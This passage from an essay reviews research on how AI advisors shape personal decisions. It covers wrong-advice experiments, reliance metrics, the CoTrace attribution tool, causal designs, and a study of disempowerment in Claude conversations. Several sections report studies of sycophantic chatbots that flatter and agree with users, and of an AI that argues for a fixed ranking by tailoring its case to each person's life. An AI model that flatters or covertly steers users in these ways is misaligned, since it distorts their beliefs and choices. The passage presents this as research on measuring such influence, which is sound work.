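In the third, with 450 people, half received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become more discerning and not just more suspicious. (The design can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.)

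A rising override rate looks like good news, yet the accuracy figures tell a less cheerful story:

| Group | Correct without the chatbot | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | −11.7 points |
| Reward and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | −18.7 points |

Reward and feedback helped people solve puzzles on their own, so they had more correct answers to lose to wrong advice. The increase in that loss may be chance, because the figures without the chatbot come from one puzzle per person. Still, there is no sign that the loss shrank, even though people rejected wrong advice twice as often. Anyone tracking Mara's override rate as a sign of independence would also need to know how well she now decides alone.

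### Giving up "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to withhold an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. A randomly chosen group had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that almost always got these questions wrong.

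The advice was optional in the first four experiments and appeared automatically in the last. In experiments 2 to 4, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything by declining to answer.

| Experiment | Declined to answer: no AI | Declined: with AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
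| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, with money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, with money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, with money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The wrong advice displaced correct answers as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge. In experiment 3 without money, wrong answers rose from 40 to 87 per cent of the total. "I don't know" answers fell by 30 points and correct answers by 17, so some people must have abandoned an answer that they knew or could have worked out.

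Only the second experiment measured confidence. With the AI, it rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 when no money was involved, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when money was involved. Without money, people who had the AI were about a third as accurate as those who didn't, and more than twice as confident.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline more often and that access to AI would weaken this effect, but they found no evidence of the weakening. In experiment 3, money made people more willing to decline, by 9 points without the AI and 6 points with it, but those with the AI still declined far less often than those without it. Money also led people to ask for the AI's advice less, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3.

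Money improved accuracy among people with the AI in all three experiments. Participants received no feedback, so some evidently had doubts or knowledge that they had not been using. Paid participants may have trusted the AI less and their own memories more. They could instead have looked the answers up elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. That is less likely, because in experiments 3 and 4 money made no difference to the accuracy of people without the AI, who had at least as much reason to look things up.

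Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the results cannot reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. That conclusion is too strong, because participants had no way of knowing that the tool was unreliable. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. Someone who assumed that the unnamed AI in the questionnaire was like the one on her phone had a fair reason to prefer its answer to no answer.

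Wrong advice can show that a person's answer depended on the AI, but whether her deference was reasonable depends on the evidence she had. Skitka's students had accurate gauges, so their errors are harder to excuse than a film viewer's. For a related reason, Jovchevski and colleagues define automation bias as requiring contrary evidence. Under their definition, a pilot who follows a wrong instruction when nothing contradicts it has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias.

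### Appropriate reliance

Someone who never follows advice will never be misled by a planted error, but will also reject good advice. Researchers therefore measure appropriate reliance, which Raees and Papangelis describe as distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

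The usual measures start from the person's first answer and the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases where exactly one of the two was right at first into four outcomes. If the AI was right, the person either switches to its answer or wrongly keeps her own. If she was right, she either keeps her answer or wrongly switches. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the two ratios that follow:

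relative AI reliance = correct switches / (correct switches + wrongly kept answers)

relative self-reliance = correctly kept answers / (correctly kept answers + wrong switches)

In an earlier example, Mara answered 100 yes-or-no questions, disagreed with the advisor on 30, and switched on 12 of those. Suppose the advisor was right on 20 of the 30 and Mara on 10. Her switch fraction is 40 per cent whichever 12 she chose, but the two ratios can differ widely:

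| Mara's 12 switches | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 where the advisor was right | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 8 where it was right, 4 where it was wrong | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 where it was right, 10 where it was wrong | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

In the middle row, Mara switches equally often whether the advisor is right or wrong. The ratios add up to 1 for anyone who does this, no matter how often that person switches. The amount by which the sum exceeds 1 therefore measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong, which no measure of the AI's share captures.

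Shaw and Nave did not record first answers, but their third experiment provides a similar figure. Without reward or feedback, people followed right advice only about 8 percentage points more often than wrong advice, but with both, the gap was about 35 points. This increase is better evidence that people were checking the advice than any change in how much they used the chatbot.

These measures can still indicate a problem where there is none. The dairy operator obeys every alert, so he is wrong whenever an alert contradicts his correct belief that a container still holds milk. His relative self-reliance is therefore zero, even though his policy is the best available.

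A single planted error would also mislead an assessor about Checking Mara. Because she has settled on a policy of following the advisor on money, she would probably accept one wrong figure as readily as Drifting Mara would. They would differ only after a run of errors, when Checking Mara went back to her notebook and revised her policy. To tell them apart, an experiment would have to last for months and let people find out how the advice had turned out.

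### Artificial tasks and small stakes

People may check advice more carefully when the decision matters to them than when it concerns the colour of a cartoon turtle. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* partly addresses this concern by describing a 2026 study of experienced readers using a commercial AI tool. Ten readers examined cases alone and then, six weeks later, with the tool. For cancers that the tool had missed, the median proportion that readers detected fell from 71 per cent without it to 39 per cent with it. The tool's errors were real rather than planted, and the unaided readings provide a comparison that Dratsch and colleagues' figures lack.

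The same readers did better with the tool than alone on healthy cases that it had wrongly flagged, so a wrong prompt does not always mislead people. The researchers also chose 60 cases, and the tool was wrong on 28 of them, a far higher error rate than a clinic would see. Reading a scan is skilled work with a right answer, so it is a better model of the dairy than of Mara's choice.

The sums of money in the experiments were small, but not trivial beside what participants earned. In Marcoccia and colleagues' third experiment, the payment rule implies that people with the AI lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, and people without it about 3 cents. The basic fee for taking part was 30 pence. A job abroad is worth vastly more, and since a few cents reduced deference, larger stakes might reduce it further. Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody knows whether they would close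 the gap. Mara, however, might defer more than the participants did, because she has a year of habit behind her and they used the AI only once, for a few minutes.

The unusually high error rate is a more serious limitation. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time, and the one used by Marcoccia and colleagues was nearly always wrong. Suppose an advisor is wrong in one consultation in 100, and people respond to it as Shaw and Nave's participants did. Right advice then adds about 45 correct answers per 100 consultations, and wrong advice removes about a quarter of a correct answer. A user could do very well by deferring every time. The experiments measure how exposed people are when an AI is wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often that exposure does harm.

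### Agreement on reasons

All of these designs need a right answer, and many personal decisions do not have one. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that this makes overreliance harder to detect when people defer on life choices, though it may matter more there. One alternative is to ask people to judge their own choices. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chatted with an AI before making decisions such as how much money to send to someone else, then rated how certain they were that their choice was the best one given their preferences. But in the film experiments, wrong advice raised people's confidence, so certainty alone is weak evidence that a choice is one's own.

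Some parts of a personal decision do have right answers. With Mara's consent, researchers could make the advisor quote a wrong rent at some point during the week, see whether she checks it, and correct it before she decides. They would learn whether she verifies facts, but not whether she would notice if the advisor pushed her toward particular values.

For values, researchers can vary an advisor's reasons separately from its recommendation. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, did this with 121 people and eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. A questionnaire first measured each person's values, from which the researchers worked out which option those values favoured. Three AI advisors then replied to each dilemma:

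- One recommended the favoured option for reasons the person cared about.
- One recommended the favoured option for other reasons, for example that a parent who keeps the family time will be free for a bigger offer later.
- One recommended the opposite option but argued for it from the person's own values, for example that the extra money is a way of caring for the children.

When people chose which advisor they would ask for advice, they most often picked the third. They chose it in 40 per cent of cases, 10 points more than the advisor that shared only their decision and 8 points more than the one that shared both. This preference weakened when they considered using the same advisors for new tasks. People were also warier of giving the AI a larger role, and the share who wanted none of the three rose from 12 per cent for consultation to 38 per cent for acting on their behalf.

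Park and colleagues measured which advisors people prefer, not whose advice they follow, and they inferred which option people favoured from a questionnaire instead of asking what they would do. But their materials could be used for an experiment on deference that needs no right answer. For each dilemma they wrote four replies, arguing for each of the two options from each of the two competing values. Researchers could assign these replies at random and then ask people to decide. People who followed the recommendation whichever value it invoked would be showing deference, whereas those who followed it only when it appealed to a value they held would be responding to its reasons.

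However, responding to reasons is not always a safeguard. People in the study were drawn to an advisor that used their own values to argue against the option those values seemed to favour. A good friend might argue this way to point out something they had overlooked, but Steered Mara's advisor might also do so, by telling her that the best way to look after her mother is to move abroad and send money home.

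## Conversation logs and the CoTrace measure of who shaped the goals

The experiments with wrong advice worked because researchers controlled what the advisor said. Nobody controlled Mara's advisor, but her conversations with it left a record, and a program called CoTrace computes human and AI shares from such records. Kim, Mindel and colleagues built CoTrace (*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, 2026) because most tools for detecting AI involvement examine only the finished work. A finished essay wouldn't show whether a student typed every word but took the thesis from a chatbot, or dictated every idea for the chatbot to type up.

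### How CoTrace assigns credit

CoTrace measures contributions to goals. A goal consists of an outcome, which is what the two parties are trying to produce, and a set of requirements that the outcome must meet. Each requirement has to be a yes-or-no test. If the outcome is a day's itinerary for Manhattan, one requirement might be a rest stop after lunch. The program works in four stages:

1. A language model splits every message into single actions, such as asking a question or setting a limit. It labels each action as shaping (proposing goals, ideas or requirements), executing (doing the work) or neither, and lists the outcomes.
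2. For each outcome, a language model extracts the requirements and notes which action created, revised or deleted each one.
3. The program searches for earlier messages close in meaning to the one that created a requirement. A language model then judges whether each action in them influenced the requirement directly, indirectly or not at all, and scores the influence from 1 to 5.
4. The program adds up the scores for each speaker.

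Direct influence means explicitly introducing or changing a requirement, and it scores 4 or 5. Indirect influence means providing something that leads the other party to introduce one, such as a question or a draft, and it scores from 1 to 3. Actions in the message that creates the requirement always score 5. The formula is:

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

M is the credit speaker p receives for requirement r in role ρ, which is either shaping or executing. I(a → r) is the influence score of action a on r, and the sum is over all of p's actions in that role.

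Suppose Mara tells the advisor that she must answer the offer by Friday and that she worries about money. The advisor asks how often she would want to see her family, and she replies that she must be able to fly home every month. The advisor adds that her rent must stay below a third of her salary. It then draws up a budget that meets these conditions and recommends accepting. The shaping credits might be:

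| Requirement | Mara | Advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Answer by Friday | 5 (stated it) | 0 |
| Fly home every month | 5 (stated it) | 3 (asked about family) |
| Rent below a third of salary | 2 (mentioned money) | 5 (stated it) |
| Total | 12 | 8 |

The advisor's share of the shaping is 8/20, or 40 per cent. If the assessor ignored indirect influence, the share would be 5/15, or 33 per cent.

The recommendation to accept adds nothing to either figure. CoTrace's instructions exclude advice and one-off decisions from the requirements, so the budget and the recommendation would most likely count as execution. Kim and colleagues asked people planning a trip how much they had contributed to executing their goal, and gave "determining where to go or not to go" as an example. Mara's whole decision is whether to go. The shaping share therefore measures who set the criteria for her choice, and an advisor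 could score low on it even if it supplied the answer.

### Broad goals and small details

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations from five chat platforms: 293 about writing, 177 about programming, 92 about data analysis and 76 about planning. Depending on the task, CoTrace attributed 75 to 89 per cent of the credit for shaping goals to people and 11 to 26 per cent to the models. It attributed 96 to 99 per cent of the credit for execution to the models.

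The models had a larger role in setting specific requirements, creating 33 per cent of them in writing, 38 per cent in planning and 47 per cent in data analysis. As conversations about data analysis went on, the models began to create more requirements than the users did. Technical work involves many details that users rarely mention, such as checks for errors and assumptions about the software.

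An advisor can have a small share of the shaping and a large share of the requirements, because the two measures count different things. Suppose the advisor adds four more financial conditions to Mara's list, such as having three months' savings. It has then created five of the seven requirements, or 71 per cent. If Mara gets 2 points on each new condition for her remark about money, the advisor has 28 of the 48 points for shaping, or 58 per cent. Its share of the broadest goal, deciding about the job, is zero, because Mara brought that goal to the conversation.

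The details may still decide the outcome. If a flat near the office would cost 30 per cent of Mara's salary, the job passes with a limit of a third and fails with a limit of a quarter, so whoever chose the limit effectively decided whether the job passes. CoTrace gives that choice the same 5 points as a condition that every possible job would meet.

The figures also depend on how much the AI explains itself. In a separate set of conversations with AI agents, which can act without first sending a message, the models created only 5 per cent of the requirements in writing tasks, 6 per cent in data analysis and 18 per cent in planning. Kim and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model played the user and another the assistant. Making the assistant send a message before each action raised its share of the requirements from 24.5 to 42.9 per cent. An agent that silently rejected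 every expensive flat would therefore get less credit for shaping Mara's plans than one that told her its price limit, even though telling her would give her more chance to object.

The assistant's share of the requirements also rose, from 31 to 70 per cent, when the simulated user gave only tentative preferences. That share seems to describe accurately who filled in the details, but it doesn't distinguish a user who is vague because she has handed over the decision from one who is vague because she doesn't care which font the report uses.

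### How reliable the labels are

One of the researchers checked samples of CoTrace's output and accepted 96.6 per cent of the goals, 92.2 per cent of the requirements and 95.1 per cent of the influence labels. Six of the nine faulty influence labels credited the wrong party. In some of these, the user had named a broad goal and the AI had worked out the specific requirement, but the judging model gave the main credit to the user. Such mistakes understate the AI's share.

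The results also depend on the judging model. Kim and colleagues mainly used GPT-5.2. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored the same requirements, its figures for how much the user shaped them had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-5.2's, so the two models put the conversations in a similar order. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the correlation was only 0.63. Llama also traced 77 per cent of the requirements it found to the assistant, compared with 37 per cent for GPT-5.2. Two assessors using different judges could therefore disagree about which party set most of the requirements, although a serious assessment would be unlikely to use the weakest judge.

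Kim and colleagues also added random errors to the labels. Even when 30 per cent of the labels were wrong, the models' share of the shaping changed by less than one percentage point. This suggests that the measure tolerates careless mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but a judge that consistently favoured one party would shift the result.

### Ten users look at their own conversations

In one study, ten students each used a chatbot to plan a day out for their visiting parents. They rated their own contribution and the chatbot's from 1 to 5, looked through CoTrace's analysis of the conversation and then rated both again.

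| Contribution | Average change | Average size of change, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|
| Own shaping of the goal | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| Chatbot's shaping of the goal | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Own execution | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| Chatbot's execution | +0.5 | 0.5 |

The clearest change was in execution, where people decided they had done less than they had thought. They also changed their minds a good deal about who had shaped the goal, but in different directions, and on average they gave the chatbot slightly less credit than before. So the ratings don't show that users generally underestimate an AI's influence on their goals. Even so, several participants were surprised by choices the chatbot had made without telling them, and nine of the ten said the analysis had helped them notice something. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

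The new ratings may not be more accurate than the old ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the scores may have anchored people's answers, and a comparison group shown made-up scores would have helped to test this. One participant objected that the tool did not count the mental work of choosing among the chatbot's suggestions. This is a serious objection to using the tool as a marker of autonomy, because self-government consists largely of weighing options, and a person can do that without typing anything.

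The same students also planned a trip with another person. In those conversations, one partner's share of shaping the goals ranged from 7 to 100 per cent, compared with 36 to 92 per cent for the student's share when planning with the chatbot. Five pairs are weak evidence about people in general, but they show that a friend can dominate a plan more completely than a chatbot.

### Why a label is not an intervention

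CoTrace credits the advisor with indirect influence because Mara mentioned monthly flights after the advisor asked about her family. She might have mentioned them anyway. The judging model decides whether a link is plausible from a single conversation, which can't show what Mara would have said if the advisor hadn't asked. The accuracy check has the same limit, since the researcher who approved the labels read the same text.

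A large collection of logs would not solve the problem. An advisor that responds to its users' tone will encourage keen users more than reluctant ones, so encouragement and acceptance will be correlated in the logs even if the advisor sways nobody. The same kind of association inflated the entropy share.

Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, explain what an experiment can do about this. They distinguish several easily confused effects. One is the effect of the advisor's policy, the rule that determines its next message from the conversation so far, including any standing instructions. An experiment identifies an effect if we could work out the effect's size from its data, given enough participants.

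| What differs | Question about people like Mara | Does randomisation identify the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Do more of them accept if researchers assign them an AI advisor? | Yes |
| Opening message | Do more accept if the advisor opens by praising the offer? | Yes, if researchers randomise that message |
| Policy | Do more accept if the advisor's instructions tell it to encourage them? | Yes, if the policy stays the same for everyone |
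| One later message | Do more accept if the advisor recommends the job at a given point? | Only if researchers randomise the message at that point |
| Whole conversation | Do more accept after this conversation than after that one? | Not without assumptions that rarely hold |

Comparisons between whole conversations can mislead because the user helps to write them. Fresh and Shin imagine researchers who randomly assign a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange down and the troll escalates it. Comparing rude conversations with civil ones would then partly mean comparing trolls with therapists. Randomisation doesn't prevent this, because it made the two groups alike at the start but didn't determine what they said afterwards.

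An advisor that learns from its users can also undermine a policy experiment. If talk of career growth persuades one participant and the advisor tries it on the next because it worked, the two participants received advice under different policies.

Researchers can get closer to measuring the effect of a single message by randomising it during the conversation. When someone asks what to do, a coin flip could decide whether the advisor recommends accepting or asks what matters most to them. This identifies the average effect of the recommendation on people who reach that point, but not the effect it would have had at another point. Fresh and Shin note that the same sympathetic sentence can sound sincere after a friendly exchange and sarcastic after a series of dismissive replies.

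Even a perfect experiment on the advisor's question about family would measure only the question's effect. To express that effect as a percentage of Mara's decision, an assessor would again need a rule for dividing credit, such as Shapley values.

### Replacing one turn

Researchers can rerun part of a conversation. Li, Fu and colleagues (2027) did this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* to find out why language models often do worse when a user gives instructions bit by bit rather than all at once. The researchers replaced one of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", then replayed the user's recorded messages and had the model write all its later replies again.

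Li and colleagues applied the method to 237 conversations in which the gradual explanation had led to a worse result. In 63.7 per cent of them, replacing at least one reply improved the final answer, although most individual replacements made no difference. Rerunning a model can itself change the answer, so they also replayed some conversations from one model without edits. The edits produced larger gains than rerunning alone.

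This is a real intervention, and it could be applied to Mara's advisor. Suppose the advisor called the job "a great opportunity" in its first reply. If replacing that reply changed its final recommendation to "decline", the original advice depended on the advisor's own earlier words as well as on the facts Mara supplied.

The method reveals much less about Mara, because her messages stay fixed. If the researchers replaced the advisor's question about her family, the replay would still include her answer that she must fly home every month. An assessor wants to know whether she would have said this without the question. Li and colleagues state that the effects they measure exclude any later adaptation by the user. The users in their conversations were also simulated. An assessor could let a language model improvise Mara's replies, but the result would describe the simulation. To learn about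 people, researchers have to vary the messages that real people receive.

### Two experiments with live conversations

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, about 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest money and how much of a prize to redistribute. They first indicated which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one whose instructions made it more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter and agree).

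Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62 per cent supported the person's initial leaning. The chat still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between such people who had no chat. Of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82 per cent predicted that it would push them further apart. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77 per cent of the considerations supported the person's leaning, and the gap narrowed by only 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, the more sycophantic one left people with opposite leanings about 0.18 standard deviations further apart.

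The experiment also shows how a log could mislead an assessor. An AI that mostly argues for what the user already favours will often appear to have persuaded her, because her choice matches its arguments. In the experiment, the ordinary chatbot pulled people away from their first leanings. This influence may often have been useful, since the chatbot also made answers more accurate on tasks that had a correct one.

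Participants didn't know that the researchers had varied the sycophancy. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale. The questions after each chat covered usefulness, enjoyment and whether people wanted the same chatbot again, so they didn't measure whether anyone felt influenced.

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) did study influence in *Annie, Are You Okay?*. They had 240 people with stock market experience rank three pharmaceutical companies as investments, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of what the person thought. For half the participants, it tied its arguments to personal details such as their job, age and values. For a separately assigned half, it matched its style to their personality. The evidence and the order of the argument stayed the same.

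Tying the arguments to people's lives raised the proportion who changed their ranking from 35.0 to 59.2 per cent. People given these tailored arguments closed about 56 per cent of the average initial distance between their ranking and the AI's, compared with 37 per cent for the others. Matching the style had no reliable effect. The result is limited because no money was at stake and the tailoring made no detectable difference to how likely people said they were to invest in each company. There was also no group without an AI, so some of the changes in both conditions may have happened because people reconsidered their rankings.

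Participants who received tailored arguments noticed the tailoring, rating it 5.57 out of 7, compared with 3.39 among the others. They also rated the AI's influence on them higher, at 5.20 compared with 4.46. Their ratings of the AI's correctness, trustworthiness and five other qualities didn't detectably change, so looking for a rise in trust wouldn't have revealed the effect. Asking people whether they felt influenced worked better, at least when the tailoring was this obvious.

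CoTrace would probably have missed it too. The AI offered the same evidence for the same kind of recommendation in both conditions, so a list of who introduced which consideration would look much the same. The conditions differed in how effectively those considerations moved people.

### Whether the contribution was legitimate

It is hard to say whether the tailored arguments in Rahman and colleagues' experiment respected people's autonomy. A good financial adviser also asks about a client's age and priorities. But the AI would have used the same personal details to defend any of the six possible rankings, so it was not looking for the one that suited the person. A reader could not tell this from the transcript of a single conversation, because each argument might look like thoughtful advice.

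Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, argues more generally that a trace cannot show whether a contribution was legitimate. In Ye's main example, a scientist reviewing a colleague's paper submits an AI-written objection. That may be acceptable if the reviewer has checked the objection, agrees with it and can defend it. Another reviewer might submit the same words without understanding them. The trace would attribute the objection to the AI in both cases.

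A case study by Kim and colleagues illustrates that a trace may not settle how to judge someone's use of AI. Two graduate students acted as teaching assistants and graded two students who had used a chatbot for an assignment. After using CoTrace, they revised three of their four estimates of how much the students had relied on the chatbot, but neither changed a grade. One assistant still gave one of the students 0, and the other gave the same student 100, because they disagreed about what a student may delegate, even with the same evidence of the AI's contribution.

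Ye suggests that institutions identify the judgments for which someone must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result and correct it if it proves wrong. This resembles Westlund's requirement that a person be ready to answer for her commitments, and it doesn't require recording every message. Ye also warns that people will hide their use of AI if disclosing it loses them credit. In one study Ye cites, journalists kept quiet about using AI because colleagues might think they were lazy. If a high share counted against people, some would move their conversations to tools that keep no log, and the measured share would fall without any change in their dependence.

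For Mara, the equivalent would be to ask her about the condition that her rent stay below a third of her salary. The log shows that the advisor introduced this condition, but not whether she has made it her own. She has if she can explain why the limit suits her, or says she would stretch it for a flat near the sea, but not if she can say only that the advisor set it.

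## Personal decisions put to chatbots

Mara's log can't show whether she stands behind her decision, but it might contain other signs of trouble. She might write that she regrets a message the advisor drafted, or ask it to decide more and more for her. Researchers have looked for such signs in real users without calculating anyone's AI share.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 68 per cent had asked AI for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion. Having asked for advice does not imply a daily habit like Mara's. In the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, only 20 per cent used AI for any purpose at least once a day.

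### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. (Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.) They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

- her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- her value judgements are not authentic to her own values; or
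- her actions are misaligned with her values.

A conversation with an AI disempowers a person if it moves her toward false beliefs, value judgments that aren't her own, or actions that don't fit her values. One example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The AI might wrongly tell her that the land is degraded scrub. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above the forest. Or she might value the forest but be short of time, and let the AI draft a public comment that doesn't express her view.

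The second and third conditions resemble the philosophers' authenticity condition, but the first is broader. On many accounts of autonomy, a person may still govern herself when an AI misinforms her, as Othello does when Iago deceives him.

Sharma and colleagues regard deference as neither a sign of disempowerment nor a problem in itself, because children rightly defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to put someone else in charge. They think it matters only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions that conflict with the person's values. Checking Mara could therefore follow her advisor on every question about money without being disempowered. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment either, unless the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their values. Their example is someone who gains GPS and forgets how to navigate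 by the stars. They would presumably say the same of Oberman's driver, who can no longer find the route alone.

A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to that in a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls the patient's access to medicines and shapes her understanding of her illness, which creates the potential for disempowerment. Actual disempowerment depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers her best interests.

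The researchers first used Claude Haiku 4.5 to discard conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000. They then used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate the potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might raise the risk: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. Where the potential was moderate or severe, they also used the model to check for evidence that disempowerment had occurred.

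The scale for actions is close to an AI share expressed in words. A user counts as "mild" if she asks for input but keeps the final say, "moderate" if she regularly delegates some significant decisions, and "severe" if she hands over many decisions in different parts of her life. Checking Mara would probably count as at least "moderate", so this scale can produce the same false alarm as an AI share.

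To test the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus matched these ratings exactly 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. The 96 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

Because severe cases are rare, even a low error rate could distort the results. If Opus wrongly rated 1 per cent of the 110,000 remaining conversations as severe, those mistakes would amount to 0.07 per cent of the full 1.5 million, close to the highest rate reported for any severe potential, 0.076 per cent. A test on 50 conversations cannot rule out an error rate that low. The first filter also missed cases, discarding about 12 per cent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues warn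 against treating the rates as precise.

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of them. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

The rates varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture. It appeared in less than 1 per cent of conversations about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. The overall average is therefore a poor estimate of the risk for someone like Mara.

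When the AI's help could distort a user's actions, the AI most often supplied a complete script, typically for a message to someone in the user's life. Users mostly invited this help. Many accepted the scripts with a word like "perfect", and few objected.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but they do not settle on a cause. People had begun to discuss riskier subjects more often, but the rate also rose within those subjects. The mix of people giving ratings may also have changed. For example, if newer models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people will give a thumbs down for mistakes, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of the rated ones.

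Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds, and to those in which they had actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, partly because the model identified many of these cases by the user's regret.

Stanford University (2026) describes a study in *Science* with a similar result. People who discussed personal conflicts with an agreeable AI became surer they were right, and still preferred that AI. User satisfaction is again weak evidence of autonomy, but the high ratings don't show that people lost anything either. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer, and some people may reasonably like a direct answer.

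### Regret as evidence

Sharma and colleagues count disempowerment as actual only when there are signs of it in the conversation itself. For beliefs, the user must adopt a false view and act on it, for example by ending a relationship. For actions, the user typically reports sending a message the AI wrote or coached, and then says that she regrets it or that it did not sound like her.

One group of about 50 such cases involved messages to family members, former partners and people the user was attracted to. Users wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Many of the messages had led to arguments, rejection or a blocked number. Across all 1.5 million conversations, the model detected actual distortion of actions in about 270 (0.018 per cent) and of beliefs in about 720 (0.048 per cent).

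These cases are good evidence that the AI determined the wording, since the recipient read sentences it had composed. They are weaker evidence that it caused the decision to write, because someone may decide to end a relationship before asking for a script. The study does not compare what users did with what they would have done without the AI, so it relies on their own accounts of events instead.

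Regret can also be about how things turned out. Suppose Mara sends her sister a message, written by the advisor, saying that she is leaving. Her sister stops answering the phone, and Mara tells the advisor, "That wasn't me." Perhaps the message never expressed what she felt, but she might not have noticed anything wrong with it if her sister had replied warmly. Researchers could separate these two explanations by asking people, after they send a message but before they get a reply, whether it expresses what they feel. They would also need a comparison group of people who write their own messages, because people regret many of those too.

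Frankfurt's account depends on what a person endorsed when she acted, so even genuine regret is hard to use as evidence. Mara might have fully endorsed the message on Tuesday and changed her mind by Friday.

Counting expressions of regret misses far more cases than it catches. Regret is recorded only if the user notices the problem, connects it with the AI and returns to the same conversation to say so, so Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably too low. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them and expressed no regret. Steered Mara would not be among the 270 either, because she is glad she took the advice. The worst cases may be people who express no regret because they have not recovered enough of their own point of view to object.

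The study found no actual distortion of value judgements. However, the researchers had no confirmed example on which to test their detection method, so this result may only mean that the method doesn't work.

### Asking for a verdict

A different approach is to count what people ask for. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, say that someone uses a language model as an oracle when she asks it for a judgement or decision on a subjective personal question, much as the ancient Greeks consulted Delphi. They distinguish four kinds of task, each with an oracle role for the AI and an alternative that leaves more of the work to the user. The examples here are adapted to Mara:

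| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Is my sister angry with me?" | Contextualizer: "What could her silence mean?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Would it be selfish to go?" | Deliberator: "How might different people see this?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I take the job?" | Strategist: "What are my options?" |
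| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer: "Write to my sister for me." | Editor: "Make my message to her warmer." |

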